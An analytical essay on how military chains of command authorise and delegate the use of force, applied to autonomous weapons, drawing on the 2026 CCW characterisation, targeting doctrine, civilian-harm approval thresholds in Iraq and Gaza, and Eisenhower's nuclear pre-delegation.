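# Authorisation and delegation of authority in military chains of command, as applied to autonomous weapons

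## Where the authority to use force comes from, and what an autonomous weapon is

The state decides whether a regular army uses force, and soldiers mostly do not choose their own targets. The state's decision passes down a chain of command to the person who fires. This chain is the line of superiors and subordinates, starting with political leaders, through which orders and authority pass. Nobody in it may do more than someone above has allowed, and superiors remain answerable for what their subordinates do. The arrangement assumes a human being at every point who can understand an order, question it, and refuse it if it is criminal.

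An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a person intervening. People decide to use it and limit what it may attack, where and for how long, but nobody picks the particular vehicle or aircraft it destroys. Such weapons predate the current debate about them; the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service in 1980. The international lawyer Aurel Sari observes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that armed forces have so far used these systems mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning now lets sensors recognise more kinds of target in more cluttered surroundings, so Sari expects autonomous targeting to spread. Lawyers and officers therefore want to know what the people who launch such a weapon have handed over,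 whether they were entitled to do so, and who is accountable for the result. The answers depend on how authority works when people choose the targets.

### One strike, from the cabinet to the operator

Suppose a state at war wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar at a known site. Its political leaders decide whether to use force at all under the UN Charter, which forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. They then give the armed forces a directive that states the operation's aim and outer limits. In a NATO operation, Sari explains, the North Atlantic Council, which represents the member governments, also defines which sets of targets planners may consider. "Enemy air defences" might be one such set, while the electricity grid might be left out or need a new decision from the member governments.

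Most major armed forces have three levels of command below the politicians. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) describes them in terms drawn largely from Western doctrine. Strategic command translates the political aim into military objectives, operational command turns those objectives into concrete tasks, and tactical command directs the units and weapons that carry them out. In the radar example, the strategic objective might be control of the air over a province, and the operational task might be to destroy the air defences along one approach to it.

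The operational commander's headquarters carries out most of the steps in choosing a target. In NATO's deliberate targeting process, as Sari describes it, the commander first issues guidance on what to look for. Intelligence staff then locate the radar, describe it and assess what it contributes to the enemy's defences, after which it goes on a list of candidate targets. Other staff check how accurate and recent the intelligence is. In a validation review, the headquarters checks whether the radar is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement permit an attack on it. If it passes, staff estimate the harm to civilians and rank the radar against other targets. Once approved, the radar goes on the Joint Prioritized Target List, which is sent down to the air, land and naval commands for execution.

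A tactical commander then assigns a unit and a weapon and orders the mission. Someone at this level usually holds release authority, which officers also call engagement authority. This is the authority to permit a weapon to be fired at a target, and its holder may keep it or pass it to the crew. NATO doctrine also requires positive identification, which means that before firing, the operator must establish, by eye or by electronic or other means, that the object about to be hit is the validated target.

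Many targets do not go through this full process. A mobile radar that switches on halfway through an operation may be gone in twenty minutes. For such cases NATO uses a shorter procedure called dynamic targeting, in which commanders apply the same kinds of criteria faster and less formally. Troops who come under direct fire act on standing rules, including those on self-defence, without consulting a target list.

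The rules of engagement apply at every stage. They are a state's own orders on when, where, against whom and with whose approval its forces may use force. They cannot permit anything forbidden by international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, and are very often stricter than it. A government that fears escalation may put every radar within 30 km of a neutral border off limits, or let local commanders attack radars but reserve the decision on any strike near a town for the operational commander.

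A strike normally needs an order, rules of engagement, target approval and release authority. The order obliges a crew to fly the mission, and the rules of engagement set what kinds of force the crew may use on it. Target approval clears a specific target, such as a radar, for attack, and release authority determines who may give permission to fire. A pilot ordered to attack an approved target still may not drop the bomb until the officer with release authority gives permission. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* compares the process to an iceberg, in which the use of the weapon is the visible part and critical decisions lie well below it.

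### Responsible command and the combatant's privilege

IHL requires this command structure. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out most of the IHL rules on attacks, defines a party's armed forces as organised forces "under a command responsible to that Party for the conduct of its subordinates". They must also have an internal disciplinary system that enforces the law of armed conflict. The United States and Turkey, among others, are not parties to the protocol, but the earlier Hague Regulations of 1907 and Third Geneva Convention of 1949 both require militias and volunteer corps to be commanded by a person responsible for his subordinates.

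A ban on shelling hospitals restrains an artillery unit because a commander can tell the gunners where the hospitals are, order them to cease fire and punish anyone who keeps firing. In an armed band with nobody in charge, the ban depends only on each member's conscience. The enemy also needs the other side to have a commander, someone whose surrender or ceasefire will bind the rest.

In exchange for submitting to command and to law, members of the armed forces other than medical staff and chaplains receive what lawyers call the combatant's privilege. Article 43 gives them the right to participate directly in hostilities. A soldier who ambushes and kills an enemy soldier in a war between states commits no crime if the attack complies with IHL, although a civilian who killed a stranger in the same way would be committing murder. If the enemy captures the soldier, it may hold him as a prisoner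 of war until the fighting ends, but it may not try him for the killing. He acted for his state, and whether the state should have gone to war is a question for the state and its leaders.

The privilege does not cover war crimes, so a soldier who shoots a prisoner commits murder, whoever gave the order. Civilians who take up arms on their own account do not have the privilege, and neither do rebels in a civil war, so their own government may prosecute them even for killing soldiers in open battle. If a gunner breaks the rules of engagement by destroying a lawful target that his commander had put off limits, his own side may court-martial him for disobeying orders, but the enemy cannot treat the act as murder.

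In return for the privilege of using force, combatants may themselves be attacked. A footnote in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) quotes the position that this applies whatever their duties and however far they are from the fighting, to staff planners as well as troops who shoot. The law thus treats an officer who approves a strike from a desk as taking part in the violence.

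### Authority, power, responsibility and accountability

Writing about autonomous weapons often confuses authority with power, and several arguments depend on the distinction. Authority is the right to decide, and in an armed force it comes from above. Power is the ability to make something happen. A technician who knows the launch code has the power to fire a missile but no authority to do so. A commander whose radio has failed keeps full authority over a battery but cannot direct it until contact is restored.

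Responsibility can mean a duty to see to something, as when an officer is responsible for checking that the target coordinates are current. It can also mean the link between a person and a past outcome that makes praise or blame fitting. Accountability means having to explain oneself to somebody who can impose consequences, such as a superior, a court martial or a parliament. A commander can be responsible for a disaster but never be held accountable for it, because no one investigates. Command responsibility is a narrow legal term for a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates.

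When a rifleman fires, he usually has both the authority and the power to do so, and responsibility for the shot is easy to place. With an autonomous weapon, the machine has the power to strike a particular object at a particular moment, but the authority comes from people who may have approved the strike an hour earlier and many kilometres away.

### The 2026 characterisation

States argued for more than a decade about which weapons they were discussing. The most widely backed wording dates from 4 September 2026, when the Group of Governmental Experts that discusses autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a report by consensus. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines paragraph 25 of the report, which describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon combined with technological components,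 all "operating together". The system must be "capable" of identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it with deadly effect without a human operator stepping in.

The word "select" is hard to interpret. Sari's longer study of target selection shows that in military practice, selecting a target means narrowing a large pool of candidates in stages, and people do much of the narrowing before anyone launches a weapon. Autonomous weapons compare what their sensors detect with a profile that people have supplied, rather than creating their own target sets. If supplying the profile counted as human intervention in the selection, no weapon would be autonomous.

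Under sub-paragraph 25(a), a weapon still counts as autonomous if people determine in advance a set of potential targets, or the characteristics of such targets, but not if the personnel who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack determine in advance the specific target or a "specific group of targets".

Hours before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained what "a specific group" means, according to the United Nations transcript of the meeting. It is a group that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A weapon sent against a category or class, within which the system determines which objects to identify, select and engage, still falls within the characterisation. For example, "the four tanks parked behind that ridge" is a specific group, while "tanks in this valley" is a class, even if the valley turns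 out to contain four tanks.

Some states wanted a stricter test. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate on 31 August, records Bangladesh arguing for "group of specific targets", so that people would have to determine every member of the group. Panama and Colombia also preferred that word order. The chair refused, saying that the word "group" would be redundant if each member had to be a target in its own right. His version would allow an officer to choose a column of vehicles and leave the weapon to distribute its warheads among them.

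Ireland raised a better objection, which Brazil had put earlier in the day. The longer a weapon travels or waits after an operator has chosen the target, the less that choice reflects what is there when the weapon strikes. A weapon that lies dormant for weeks could escape the characterisation because a person once picked its targets. In response, the chair added the words "and the moment of engagement" to his revised draft that afternoon. The understanding he recorded on the final day depends on who determined the group and does not mention how long before the strike they did so.

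The phrase "operating together" is also ambiguous, and looser than the earlier drafts' "functionally integrated". Sari reads the earlier wording as limiting the system to parts the weapon needs in order to work. That would exclude a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, in a network where one sensor finds a target, a second confirms it and the nearest launcher fires, the components that make up the "system" may change from one engagement to the next. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old. Sari doubts this, and his argument is stronger, at least on the plain wording.

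The word "capable" also widens the scope. The chair stated that only a system's capability matters, not its purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered proposals framed in terms of purpose but not adopted them. Sari worries that sensors and data-processing tools might then count as parts of a weapon merely because they could supply one with data, and might need the legal review that Additional Protocol I prescribes for new weapons. Australia told the meeting that the text was not meant to cover systems that only supply information.

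The group treated paragraph 25 as a working characterisation, open to later revision, and it has not become law. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the convention's review conference agreed in November 2026 only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling the instrument's legal status.

### A cruise missile, a homing drone and a loitering munition

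A cruise missile fired at the coordinates of the radar from the strike described earlier may steer itself for hundreds of kilometres, correct for wind and match the terrain below against a stored map. It is still not autonomous in the relevant sense, because people chose the radar as its target and the missile only delivers the warhead.

*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington research institute CNAS, counts the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, a cruise missile the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, as an autonomous weapon because it could lock on to a ship other than the one its crew had in mind. The crew fired it along a bearing towards an enemy ship at an estimated range. If the missile found nothing there, it used radar to search the area the ship could have reached since launch.

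The operator of a small attack drone might mark a truck on a video screen, after which the drone tracks the truck's image and dives on it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. This drone falls outside the characterisation because the operator determined the specific target. Homing of this sort dates back to at least May 1943, when, by CNAS's account, the American "Fido" torpedo was steering towards the sound of German submarines. The drone remains outside the characterisation only while it stays on the truck it was given. If it loses the image behind a building and its software is allowed to settle on a similar truck on the other side, the drone is selecting its own target.

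A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it has something to attack. It resembles the homing drone when an operator watches the video and picks the target, but it is an autonomous weapon when it is sent to search an area for anything that matches a stored profile. Many designs could do both, which makes paragraph 25 hard to apply, because the general definition depends on what a system can do while the exception depends on what people did in a particular attack. The most sensible reading is probably that such a munition is an autonomous weapon, which a state should test and review as one, and that the exception covers attacks in which a person picks the target. The chair's insistence that the parts of the paragraph form a single package is consistent with this reading but doesn't quite establish it.

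After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military developed a munition that searched for its own targets, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, to find mobile missile launchers that fired and then hid. According to CNAS, it could fly out 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and destroy any object whose signature matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they judged the risk of hitting the wrong target too high, especially as the search area or duration grew.

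### The radar example

In a simpler mission of the same type, a commander releases loitering munitions against air-defence radars in a box 10 km by 10 km, for two hours. Intelligence indicates that several mobile radars are operating there, but they move often and nobody knows where any of them is at a given moment. The political leadership has approved enemy air defences as a set of targets, the rules of engagement permit attacks on them, and the commander holds release authority.

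The commander sends six munitions, each of which can strike once, so there can be at most six engagements. That limit is the last of the mission parameters, the limits that people set for an autonomous weapon. The others are a target class (objects whose emissions match those of known air-defence radars), an area of 100 square kilometres and a period of two hours. Once over the area, each munition compares the radar signals it receives with its library and dives on a source that matches. Under the chair's test, the commander has chosen a class, and the munitions are autonomous weapons. If a scout had reported three radars in a particular orchard and the commander had sent the munitions against those three, the targets would have been a specific group. If the area were a box around the orchard 200 metres wide instead of 10 km, the two cases would look nearly alike from the air. The test would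 still be whether the personnel identified those radars, and the chair's statement gives no size below which the radars in an area count as a specific group.

The munitions fall within paragraph 25 because their warheads can kill a radar's crew, which gives them the required capability. This applies even though the radar is a machine and a strike on it may kill nobody.

The example is easy in one important respect, because military radars are what IHL calls military objectives by nature. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts them with a civilian bus that carries troops for a day and then returns to its ordinary route. A weapon targeting the bus might strike after it had become civilian again, whereas a military radar is far less likely to change its status. The ICRC would restrict autonomous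 weapons to targets like the radar. Even with such a target, two hours is long enough for the crew to park beside a clinic or try to surrender.

In the strike on the fixed site, staff officers validated one radar, a commander approved it by name, and an operator confirmed that the object ahead was the listed radar. In the box, the officers have approved a description and an area of ground rather than a specific radar on a list. The munition's software makes the final match between the description and a real object after the commander has given the order.

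## How commanders delegate authority to subordinates

The commander who sends six munitions after the radars holds release authority because a superior delegated it. The superior sets limits on that authority, can revoke it, and remains answerable for how the subordinate uses it. Large forces need delegation because one person can direct only so many others. As NDU Press (2017) explains in a chapter for American officers, the overall commander therefore divides the force among subordinate commanders and grants each of them authority.

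### What a grant has to settle

Suppose the operational commander lets the air commander approve attacks on mobile air-defence radars in one province from 1 to 15 March. The air commander may approve an attack only if the staff expect it to kill no more than five civilians and no hospital lies within 500 metres of the radar. The air commander may pass this authority to his squadron commanders, who may not pass it any lower, and the operational commander can withdraw it at any time.

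An order delegating authority specifies who grants the authority, who receives it, what it covers, its conditions and duration, whether the recipient may delegate it further, and how it ends. Gaps in any of these cause problems. If the order names "the air staff" instead of a particular post, two officers may each assume that the other is deciding. If it gives no end date, authority granted for an emergency continues after the emergency is over.

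Peacetime rules often state these points explicitly. The U.S. Army's command policy regulation, *AR 600–20* (2025), requires the senior commander of a base who delegates duties to do so in writing and to state the duties and when the delegation ends. Australia's Defence Act, as reproduced in AustLII's *Delegations by the Governor-General*, lets the head of the defence department and the chief of the defence force delegate their joint power to issue Defence Instructions. They may delegate it only to two people holding specified posts, who must also exercise it jointly, so issuing an instruction still requires two people to agree.

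In combat, a battalion commander may delegate authority informally, in one sentence over the radio. In Joint Staff J7's *Authorities* (2016), trainers who observe American headquarters note that US doctrine does not define "authorities", although staffs use the word constantly. They recommend a table showing who may approve what.

Superiors also keep some decisions for themselves. In the example, the operational commander keeps the decision on any attack likely to kill more than five civilians. Officers call this withheld authority, meaning that the superior expressly reserves it and subordinates must ask before acting. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), its doctrine manual on command, tells commanders to identify such decisions when deciding how much to delegate.

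US law does not allow a combatant commander, the senior officer who runs operations in a region such as the Middle East, to delegate his statutory command authority. He can delegate operational control, a narrower authority to organise forces, assign tasks and direct missions, which does not by itself extend to discipline or logistics. Tactical control is narrower still and covers the detailed direction of movements needed for a particular task. Authority therefore narrows as it passes down the chain, and no commander can delegate more than he holds.

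A superior can revoke a delegation without consent, but he needs to reach the person who holds it. A squadron commander whose radio has failed will go on approving attacks under an authority that his superior withdrew an hour ago. Anyone granting authority should therefore first consider whether he will be able to withdraw it. Rules of engagement partly address this problem. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a reference work for American military lawyers, describes them as a way to make commanders' actions reflect national policy, particularly when commanders may be unable to communicate with higher authority.

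### Tasks, direct orders and abdication

A commander delegates authority when he lets a subordinate make decisions about force, such as when an air commander may choose which radars to attack and when. An intelligence officer asked to find out whether a radar is still transmitting has a task. He must report the answer, but he makes no decision about force. If the commander orders a pilot to destroy a particular radar at 04:00, the commander has made the decision, and the pilot must carry it out unless the order is unlawful.

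A single message can do all of these things, which makes it easy to mistake permission for instruction. Joint Staff J7 points out that even where American rules of engagement permit force, commanders and operators must still decide whether to use it, and the situation may call for restraint.

A superior abdicates authority when he hands over a decision without setting limits, stops watching how the subordinate uses the authority, or gives up the means of taking it back, though this can look like delegation on paper. For example, a colonel abdicates if he tells a captain to "use your judgement" about a strike beside a crowded market because he would rather not make the decision himself. The U.S. Army warns against this sort of thing in *ADP 6-0*, which says the higher commander should identify and reduce risk, including ethical risk, as far as possible, and should not force unnecessary risk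 decisions on subordinates.

### Passing authority further down

Under an old legal maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, a delegate may not delegate. A superior picks a subordinate because he trusts that person's judgement. If the subordinate quietly hands the decision to somebody else, it no longer rests on the judgement the superior trusted, and the superior may not know who is making it.

In practice, the maxim against sub-delegation is a presumption that permission can override. The U.S. Code's *Scope of delegation of functions* (1951) lets the President delegate a function that the law vests in him unless the law forbids it or specifies who may receive it. It does not require express authorisation where the law would already presume that an official acts on the President's authority. For military justice, the U.S. Code's *Art. 140. Delegation by the President* goes further and allows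 him to "provide for the subdelegation of any such authority". A chain of command could not work without sub-delegation, since authority has to pass through several ranks to reach a pilot. The validity of each step depends on whether the original grant allows it.

Each additional step of delegation has drawbacks. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* (2024), a law review article on the American presidency, lists several: voters and legislators find it harder to hold anyone to account, the subordinate may depart from what the superior wanted, and junior officials are generally less alert to the full range of foreign policy concerns. Delegating war-related decisions below the defence secretary also moves control from civilians to the military. The stakes can be very high, as when President Eisenhower gave seven military officials the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The article also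 finds that Congress, and even the President, do not always know the full range of delegations, and a president can hardly supervise or revoke a delegation he does not know about.

### Authority can be delegated, responsibility cannot

Armies teach a maxim that the U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* states as "While commanders can delegate authority, they cannot delegate responsibility." Under the manual, subordinates are accountable to their commanders for how they use the authority, while commanders remain "solely responsible and accountable" for what their subordinates do.

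The word "solely" in *ADP 6-0* is too strong. The U.S. Army's *AR 600–20* describes commanders as assigning portions of both their responsibility and their authority to subordinates, whom they may hold responsible, while keeping overall responsibility themselves. Elsewhere, *ADP 6-0* also gives subordinates both responsibility and authority for fulfilling the commander's intent. The two documents make better sense together if delegating authority makes the subordinate responsible without reducing the commander's responsibility. The squadron commander then becomes responsible for the attacks he approves, while the air commander who gave him the authority remains fully responsible.

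A commander who delegates authority remains responsible for how subordinates use it. A general can't escape blame for a dangerous decision by giving it to a major, so he has reason to choose the major carefully, give him clear limits and find out what he did. Whether a court could convict the general of a crime depends on the separate law of command responsibility.

### Mission command

The most influential military approach to how much a superior should leave to subordinates comes from nineteenth-century Prussia. After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena, reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought detailed plans lost their value after the first serious encounter with the enemy. He wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders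 and leave tactical details to subordinates. The German army codified this approach, known as *Auftragstaktik*, in its 1888 regulations.

In what American and many other Western forces now call mission command, the superior states the aim, the resources and the time available, and the subordinate chooses the means. The U.S. Army uses as a model the letter Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman in April 1864. Grant told Sherman to break up the opposing Confederate army and get as far into enemy country as he could, damaging its resources for war. He added that he did not intend to set out a plan of campaign.

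Subordinates can have considerable freedom. Under *Auftragstaktik*, leaders had to adapt to the situation as they saw it, even if that meant departing from earlier instructions. For example, an officer sent to seize a bridge so that the army could cross a river might find the bridge destroyed and seize a ford instead, disobeying the wording of the order but still doing what his superior wanted.

Delegating decisions works only if the subordinate is trained and knows what the operation is for. His superior also needs evidence of his competence, because the superior is relying on decisions he will not see. The American manual recommends understanding the intent of commanders two levels up, so that an officer whose orders no longer fit the situation can still work out what would help. This understanding takes time to build and, as the manual warns, is perishable.

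The subordinate must also be able to refuse. An aim such as "clear the village by noon" can be pursued by criminal means as well as lawful ones, and a superior may give a criminal order outright. Soldiers have a duty to disobey plainly criminal orders, so a subordinate's conscience and legal training act as a check when the superior is absent or is himself acting wrongly. Finally, the subordinate can be punished. A captain who exceeds his authority may lose his command or face a court martial, which gives him a reason to stay within it when nobody is watching.

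Under mission command, how much authority a commander should delegate depends on the situation. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* bases the right degree of control on the level of risk, training and trust, and on legal and ethical ambiguity. Crossing a river under fire requires several units to act in sequence and calls for tight control, whereas a pursuit offers more room for initiative. A contributor to War Room, the U.S. Army War College's online journal, blames lack of trust and bureaucratic aversion to risk for leaders' failure to apply the principles of mission command at their home bases, and wonders whether better doctrine can fix that.

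### Why expected civilian deaths raise the level of approval

Commanders tend to withhold authority over strikes likely to kill many civilians, even when they delegate freely in other matters. A single such strike can make a government lose allies or public support, and a squadron commander is badly placed to judge that risk. Referring a strike upwards also brings in officers who have access to more intelligence and are not under the same pressure to hit the target.

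Commanders usually delegate authority by setting a numerical threshold for expected civilian harm. Before a strike, staff forecast the harm to civilians and civilian buildings, which American forces call a collateral damage estimate. An officer at the lower level may approve the strike if the forecast is below the threshold, but must refer it to a higher level if the forecast is above it. Staff can also change the forecast by changing the attack, for instance by using a smaller bomb or striking at night.

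Such a threshold determines who may approve an attack, but an approved attack can still be unlawful. IHL prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. An attack likely to kill three civilians to destroy one empty truck may therefore be unlawful whoever approves it. A threshold is also only as reliable as the estimate of civilian harm it is applied to. Two wars show how much both the threshold and the estimate matter.

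### Iraq, 2003

According to Human Rights Watch's *Off Target* (2003), Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to personally authorise every strike during the invasion of Iraq that was expected to cause more than thirty civilian casualties. Marc Garlasco, who worked on the Pentagon's targeting at the time, recalls a threshold one death lower. In Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up to 29 civilians to take out Saddam Hussein*, he says that a strike on Saddam could risk up to 29 deaths without difficulty, but that one risking thirty had to go to Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush.

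After the main fighting, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who had commanded the air war, said at an internal briefing and in a later interview that commanders had proposed more than fifty strikes above the threshold and that all were approved. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported this in July 2003, drawing on the *New York Times*. Business Insider quotes the journalist Andrew Cockburn as concluding that higher approval was "pretty much pro forma".

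That may be right, but a perfect approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because a threshold can also work by discouraging requests. A senior official at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, told Human Rights Watch that staff had started with more than 11,000 aim points, discarded many and reduced the expected harm at many others. They ended up with 24 to 28 planned targets of particular concern, briefed them all the way up to Bush, and struck 20. (Moseley's count is of proposed strikes rather than planned targets, which may explain the difference.) The need to justify a target to Rumsfeld may have helped to shrink the list before he saw it. But these figures don't show that he ever provided an independent check.

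A more serious limitation of the threshold was that it sorted strikes by the number of civilians likely to die, but did not test whether the intended target was in the building. On 5 April 2003, American aircraft bombed a house in Basra to kill General Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as "Chemical Ali", and killed seventeen civilians. Two days later a bomber dropped four 2,000-pound bombs on a house in Baghdad where intelligence had placed Saddam Hussein, killing an estimated eighteen. Both men survived. Human Rights Watch blames the practice of locating leaders by their satellite phones, whose coordinates were accurate only to within 100 metres. Commanders continued the practice throughout the main fighting, although the leadership strikes kept missing their targets.

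### Gaza, from October 2023

At 1 pm on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas-led gunmen attacked southern Israel, the Israeli military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a *New York Times* investigation, describes the order. Kingsley and his colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymously, and checked the text of military orders with officers familiar with the orders.

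Israeli procedure has four levels of risk to civilians, allowing for no deaths, up to five, up to ten and up to twenty. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk up to five deaths and only rarely ten or more. The order made the highest level, up to twenty deaths, the standard one.

It also widened the range of targets. Earlier campaigns had concentrated on senior commanders, arms depots and rocket launchers, but officers could now also target the lowest-ranking fighters, including at home with their families. Warning shots before a strike became optional, and officers rarely used them. Senior commanders still had to authorise strikes near sensitive sites such as schools or clinics, and they regularly did. On a few occasions, senior generals, and sometimes political leaders, approved strikes on Hamas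 leaders that they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians.

The Israeli limit of 20 was lower than the American threshold of 2003, but the Israeli order delegated more in other respects. It covered thousands of minor targets, so officers could use it repeatedly. The Israeli military fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks of the war. Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times the most it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere since its founding a decade earlier.

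For two days the high command also limited the total. An order of 8 October allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger no more than 500 civilians a day, which 25 strikes at the maximum of 20 would have used up. Officials described this to the newspaper as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a law of war scholar at West Point, said that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota. Once the high command removed the limit, officers could approve as many strikes as they considered lawful. A limit per strike, without a limit on the number of strikes, puts no ceiling on the harm that a delegation permits. (The six munitions in the radar mission do set a ceiling on attacks, though not on deaths.)

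The Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but told the newspaper that it had consistently used "means and methods that adhere to the rules of law". It called the conflict unprecedented, citing the scale of the Hamas attack, the militants' practice of hiding among civilians and their extensive tunnels. It argued that these factors affect the choice of military objectives and which precautions are feasible. A senior officer told Kingsley and his colleagues that the leadership had believed Israel faced an existential threat and had feared a further invasion from Lebanon.

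The reply partly explains why the military delegated more authority. An army under surprise attack on several fronts cannot send every decision to its chief of staff, and no rule of IHL sets a limit of twenty or any other number. The reply explains less well why the military applied the same limit to low-ranking fighters as to more important targets, or how it checked what officers did with their new authority.

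### When a superior may not delegate

Some delegations are invalid because the superior has no authority to make them. An American base commander, for example, cannot let a deputy convene general courts-martial, because *AR 600–20* does not allow senior commanders to delegate that power. Nor can a superior authorise a subordinate to break the law. The October order could authorise officers to approve lawful strikes that risked up to 20 civilian lives, but it could not make an excessive strike lawful, so officers could not assume that they were free to approve every strike within that limit.

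In other cases, a superior may validly delegate a decision but still be wrong to do so. He may place it too low, with someone who lacks the information or time to make it properly. A mid-ranking officer in Gaza could assess his own strike but could not judge the cumulative effect of hundreds of strikes by other officers. Only the high command could do that, and it dropped its own daily limit. Commanders can address this problem without sending every decision to the top. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, proposes that a second authority approve strikes recommended by AI when the expected civilian harm exceeds a set level. Each unit would specify that person's rank and the maximum delay.

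The scope of delegated authority can also be too wide for the conditions attached to it. Authority to risk 20 lives to kill a senior commander differs from authority to risk 20 lives to kill any fighter, so a careful superior would tie the limit to the value of the target. The Israeli leadership did so on 5 November 2023, when it began to require special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to its infantry.

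The evidence against the Israeli system is strongest on supervision. Officers often estimated how many civilians were in a building from phone use in the surrounding neighbourhood, and hours could pass between the estimate and the strike. On 16 November 2023, in a largely depopulated part of Gaza City, a strike that the military says it aimed at a tunnel hit a house sheltering 52 people, where the neighbourhood method would have given an estimate of only a handful. Two survivors counted at least 42 dead. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets told Kingsley and his colleagues that the military rarely tried to count the civilian dead when it reviewed strikes. Without such counts, a general who had authorised subordinates to risk up to 20 lives could not know whether they were staying within the limit.

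The high command could still take back authority it had granted. By late January 2024 it required special permission for nearly all strikes that endangered more than ten civilians, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders. The newspaper knew of only two officers who had lost their posts over the air campaign, both after a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers, and of nobody who had faced charges. The military said that a panel was investigating hundreds of strikes.

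## Permission to fire given in advance

Israel's order of 7 October limited how many civilian deaths officers could risk, but an officer still looked at each proposed strike and decided. In pre-delegation, a superior goes further and authorises fire before any target exists. He states the conditions, for instance that an aircraft has crossed a certain line and has not answered a radio challenge, and names who may fire if they are met.

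The main advantage of giving permission in advance is speed, because the person at the weapon does not have to ask. It also lets a force keep fighting after the enemy has destroyed its headquarters or jammed its radios, which gives the enemy less reason to attack either. The superior can also spend days on the decision and consult lawyers and maps, when during an attack there might be only a minute to decide.

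A commander who gives permission to fire in advance approves a description of the conditions for firing, and gives up judging the facts as they turn out. Anything he left out of the description will affect the decision only if someone notices it at the time. A colonel with advance permission may still hold his fire because something looks wrong, but a machine given the same conditions fires once its sensors register a match. Armed forces have used both arrangements for decades, along with several in between.

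### Eisenhower and the nuclear commanders

The most dangerous permission of this kind also left much to the discretion of the people who held it. In 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions that let American air-defence forces use nuclear weapons against a bomber attack on the United States. He approved guidelines for a wider authorisation in May 1957, and in late 1959 he approved the instructions themselves, addressed to the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air Commands. The National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington, published this chronology in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) after a long effort to get the papers declassified.

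A Soviet attack on Washington might have killed Eisenhower, or cut him off, before he could order a response, so he allowed his commanders to use nuclear weapons when time and circumstances clearly did not allow a decision by the president. Minor incidents did not justify this. Abroad, according to the National Security Archive (2001), Soviet or Chinese forces had to attack major American forces "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective". *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) notes that the American commander in Europe could have answered even a purely conventional invasion of West Germany with nuclear weapons if it had overwhelmed his troops. But he could not automatically strike Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack.

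The instructions to the Strategic Air Command, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, made the authority "effective only until it is possible to communicate with the President" or someone empowered to act for him. (JCS stands for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services.) Commanders also had to make sure that nobody assumed the authority through accident or misinformation. Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Draft), summarises an earlier version from February 1957, which limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president immediately. Eisenhower also did not want them to sub-delegate without his approval. Documents that the National Security Archive later released give the general commanding the Seventh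 Army in Europe as an example.

The grant had named recipients, limits and an end, but somebody under attack would have had to decide whether its conditions were met. An admiral at sea might have no direct evidence that anyone had bombed the United States. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to identify every possible means of communication beforehand and try them all. Only when he had established that communications were impossible could he assume that an attack had occurred. A large enough technical failure would have looked much the same from his headquarters. The same instructions told him to warn the crews of his manned forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets, which kept part of the decision open for some hours, but he could not recall a ballistic missile.

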